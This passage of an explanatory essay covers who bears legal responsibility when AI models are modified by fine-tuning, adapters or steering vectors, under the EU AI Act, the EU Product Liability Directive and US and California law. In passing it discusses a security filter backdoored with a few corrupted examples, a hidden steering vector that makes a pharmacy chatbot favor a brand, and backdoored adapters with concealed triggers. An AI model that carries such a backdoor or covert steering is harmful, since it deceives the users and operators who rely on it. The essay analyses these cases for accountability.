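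Records like these help people who come forward with a complaint but are poor at catching misuse, because someone planning an attack won't hand over the transcript. This is why Anthropic keeps the full text of requests to its strongest models. A sensible compromise is to keep the log of keys for years, since it contains little about users, and to delete conversations quickly. A law that required logs on private computers would intrude on far more people and be easy to evade.

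### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it, to write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use, as a rough threshold, a modification that takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider then has to document only the modification.

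A common estimate of training computation is 6 operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, some 80,000 times the computation in this example. The modifier would need to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. When modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines set fixed thresholds instead. The lower one, for models outside the most powerful class, is one-third of 10²³ operations, still about 800 times the computation in this example.

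Almost no LoRA adapter will reach these thresholds, and no knowledge edit or steering vector will, since these take even less computation. Yet a handful of corrupted examples was enough to plant a backdoor in Lelle's security filter. The rule spares small businesses from paperwork designed for large developers, which is reasonable, but computation is a poor indicator of how dangerous a change is. Abraham and Bucknall suggest other triggers for disclosure, such as a new capability, a measurable change in behavior or the replacement of an important component.

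A separate part of the AI Act regulates complete systems according to their purpose. A company that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it does no training.

The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Camargo doubts that hidden steering would automatically fall under the ban, because each nudge may be too small for anyone to show that it harmed a particular person.

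### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability for a defect that appeared after the sale. The new directive removes this defense if the defect comes from something still within the *manufacturer's control*, such as an update. Control includes changes that the manufacturer makes or allows someone else to make.

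If the pharmacy sold its chatbot under its own name, the directive would probably treat it as the manufacturer. The pharmacy asked for the vector, so the change was within its control even though the cloud company's employee loaded it. The woman could claim against the pharmacy without finding out whose idea the change was. The log would matter more when the pharmacy and the cloud company argued over who should bear the cost.

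Responsibility moves to anyone who makes a *substantial modification* outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result to others, because that person becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The test does not depend on the amount of computation used, so a company that removes the safeguards from an open model with a small adapter and sells the result could easily meet it while staying far below the AI Act's computation threshold.

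The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software that someone supplies outside a business. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If the company loads a hobbyist's free adapter into its product, it can't shift that liability to the hobbyist under these rules.

Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, including logs, and must presume a defect if it refuses. A company that never kept a log has none to disclose, so some companies could be tempted not to keep records. The directive partly addresses this by letting a court presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

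Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover most of Camargo's scenarios, because they involve only harms such as paying too much for a painkiller or getting politically slanted answers.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to either of these. Federal consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, and Camargo cites Federal Trade Commission guidance that companies should disclose payments that could affect how people view a recommendation. A secret payment to favor brand C would be a natural target for enforcement, whatever method the company used.

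California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but the law doesn't define how large a modification must be to count as substantial. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including any unauthorized change to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A steering vector doesn't change the weights, so this category would seem not to cover an employee who secretly loaded one, even if the result were equally harmful.

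Another California law that took effect at the same time prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify which of them should pay.

In the United States, that question mostly falls to state courts, under ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. Judges are still deciding whether those rules cover chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the parties later settled, so there was no final ruling. Someone injured by a modified model in the United States may therefore have to prove more than someone in Europe would, and no national rule defines who counts as the model's manufacturer.

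### Responsibility and control

*Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that each person should answer for the choices they controlled. The company that trains a model answers for testing and releasing it, the company that builds a product answers for what it lets the model do, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers have separate duties.

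This fits the pharmacy case well. The developer had custody of the original weights but no control over the vector. The cloud company had the file and the means to load it. The pharmacy never possessed the vector, but its request started the process, so it would escape blame under a rule that blamed whoever held the key.

Other arrangements also separate custody from control. A host can suspend a fine-tuned model that only its customer may use, an escrow agent may possess an adapter that it can't decrypt, and a holder with a veto can block others from using a key that it can't use alone.

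People can also have control without the knowledge to use it well. A clinic that loads a backdoored adapter decides whether to load it, but may have no realistic way to find the trigger. Calling the clinic careless would be harsh if it checked the signature and ran sensible tests. European product law can still make a company in that position pay compensation if it sells the product. The reasoning is that a business can insure itself and sue its supplier more easily than an injured patient can.

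A simple version of the principle would also reward people for giving up control. A developer could publish a dangerous module and say that it no longer controls how anyone uses it. Buytaert accepts that releasing open weights may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control, and would let governments block a release that made a catastrophe much easier, if blocking it would reduce the danger. The same reasoning should apply after a release. A developer that chose to make a key impossible to withdraw remains responsible for that choice, and a company that switched off its own log is responsible for that too.
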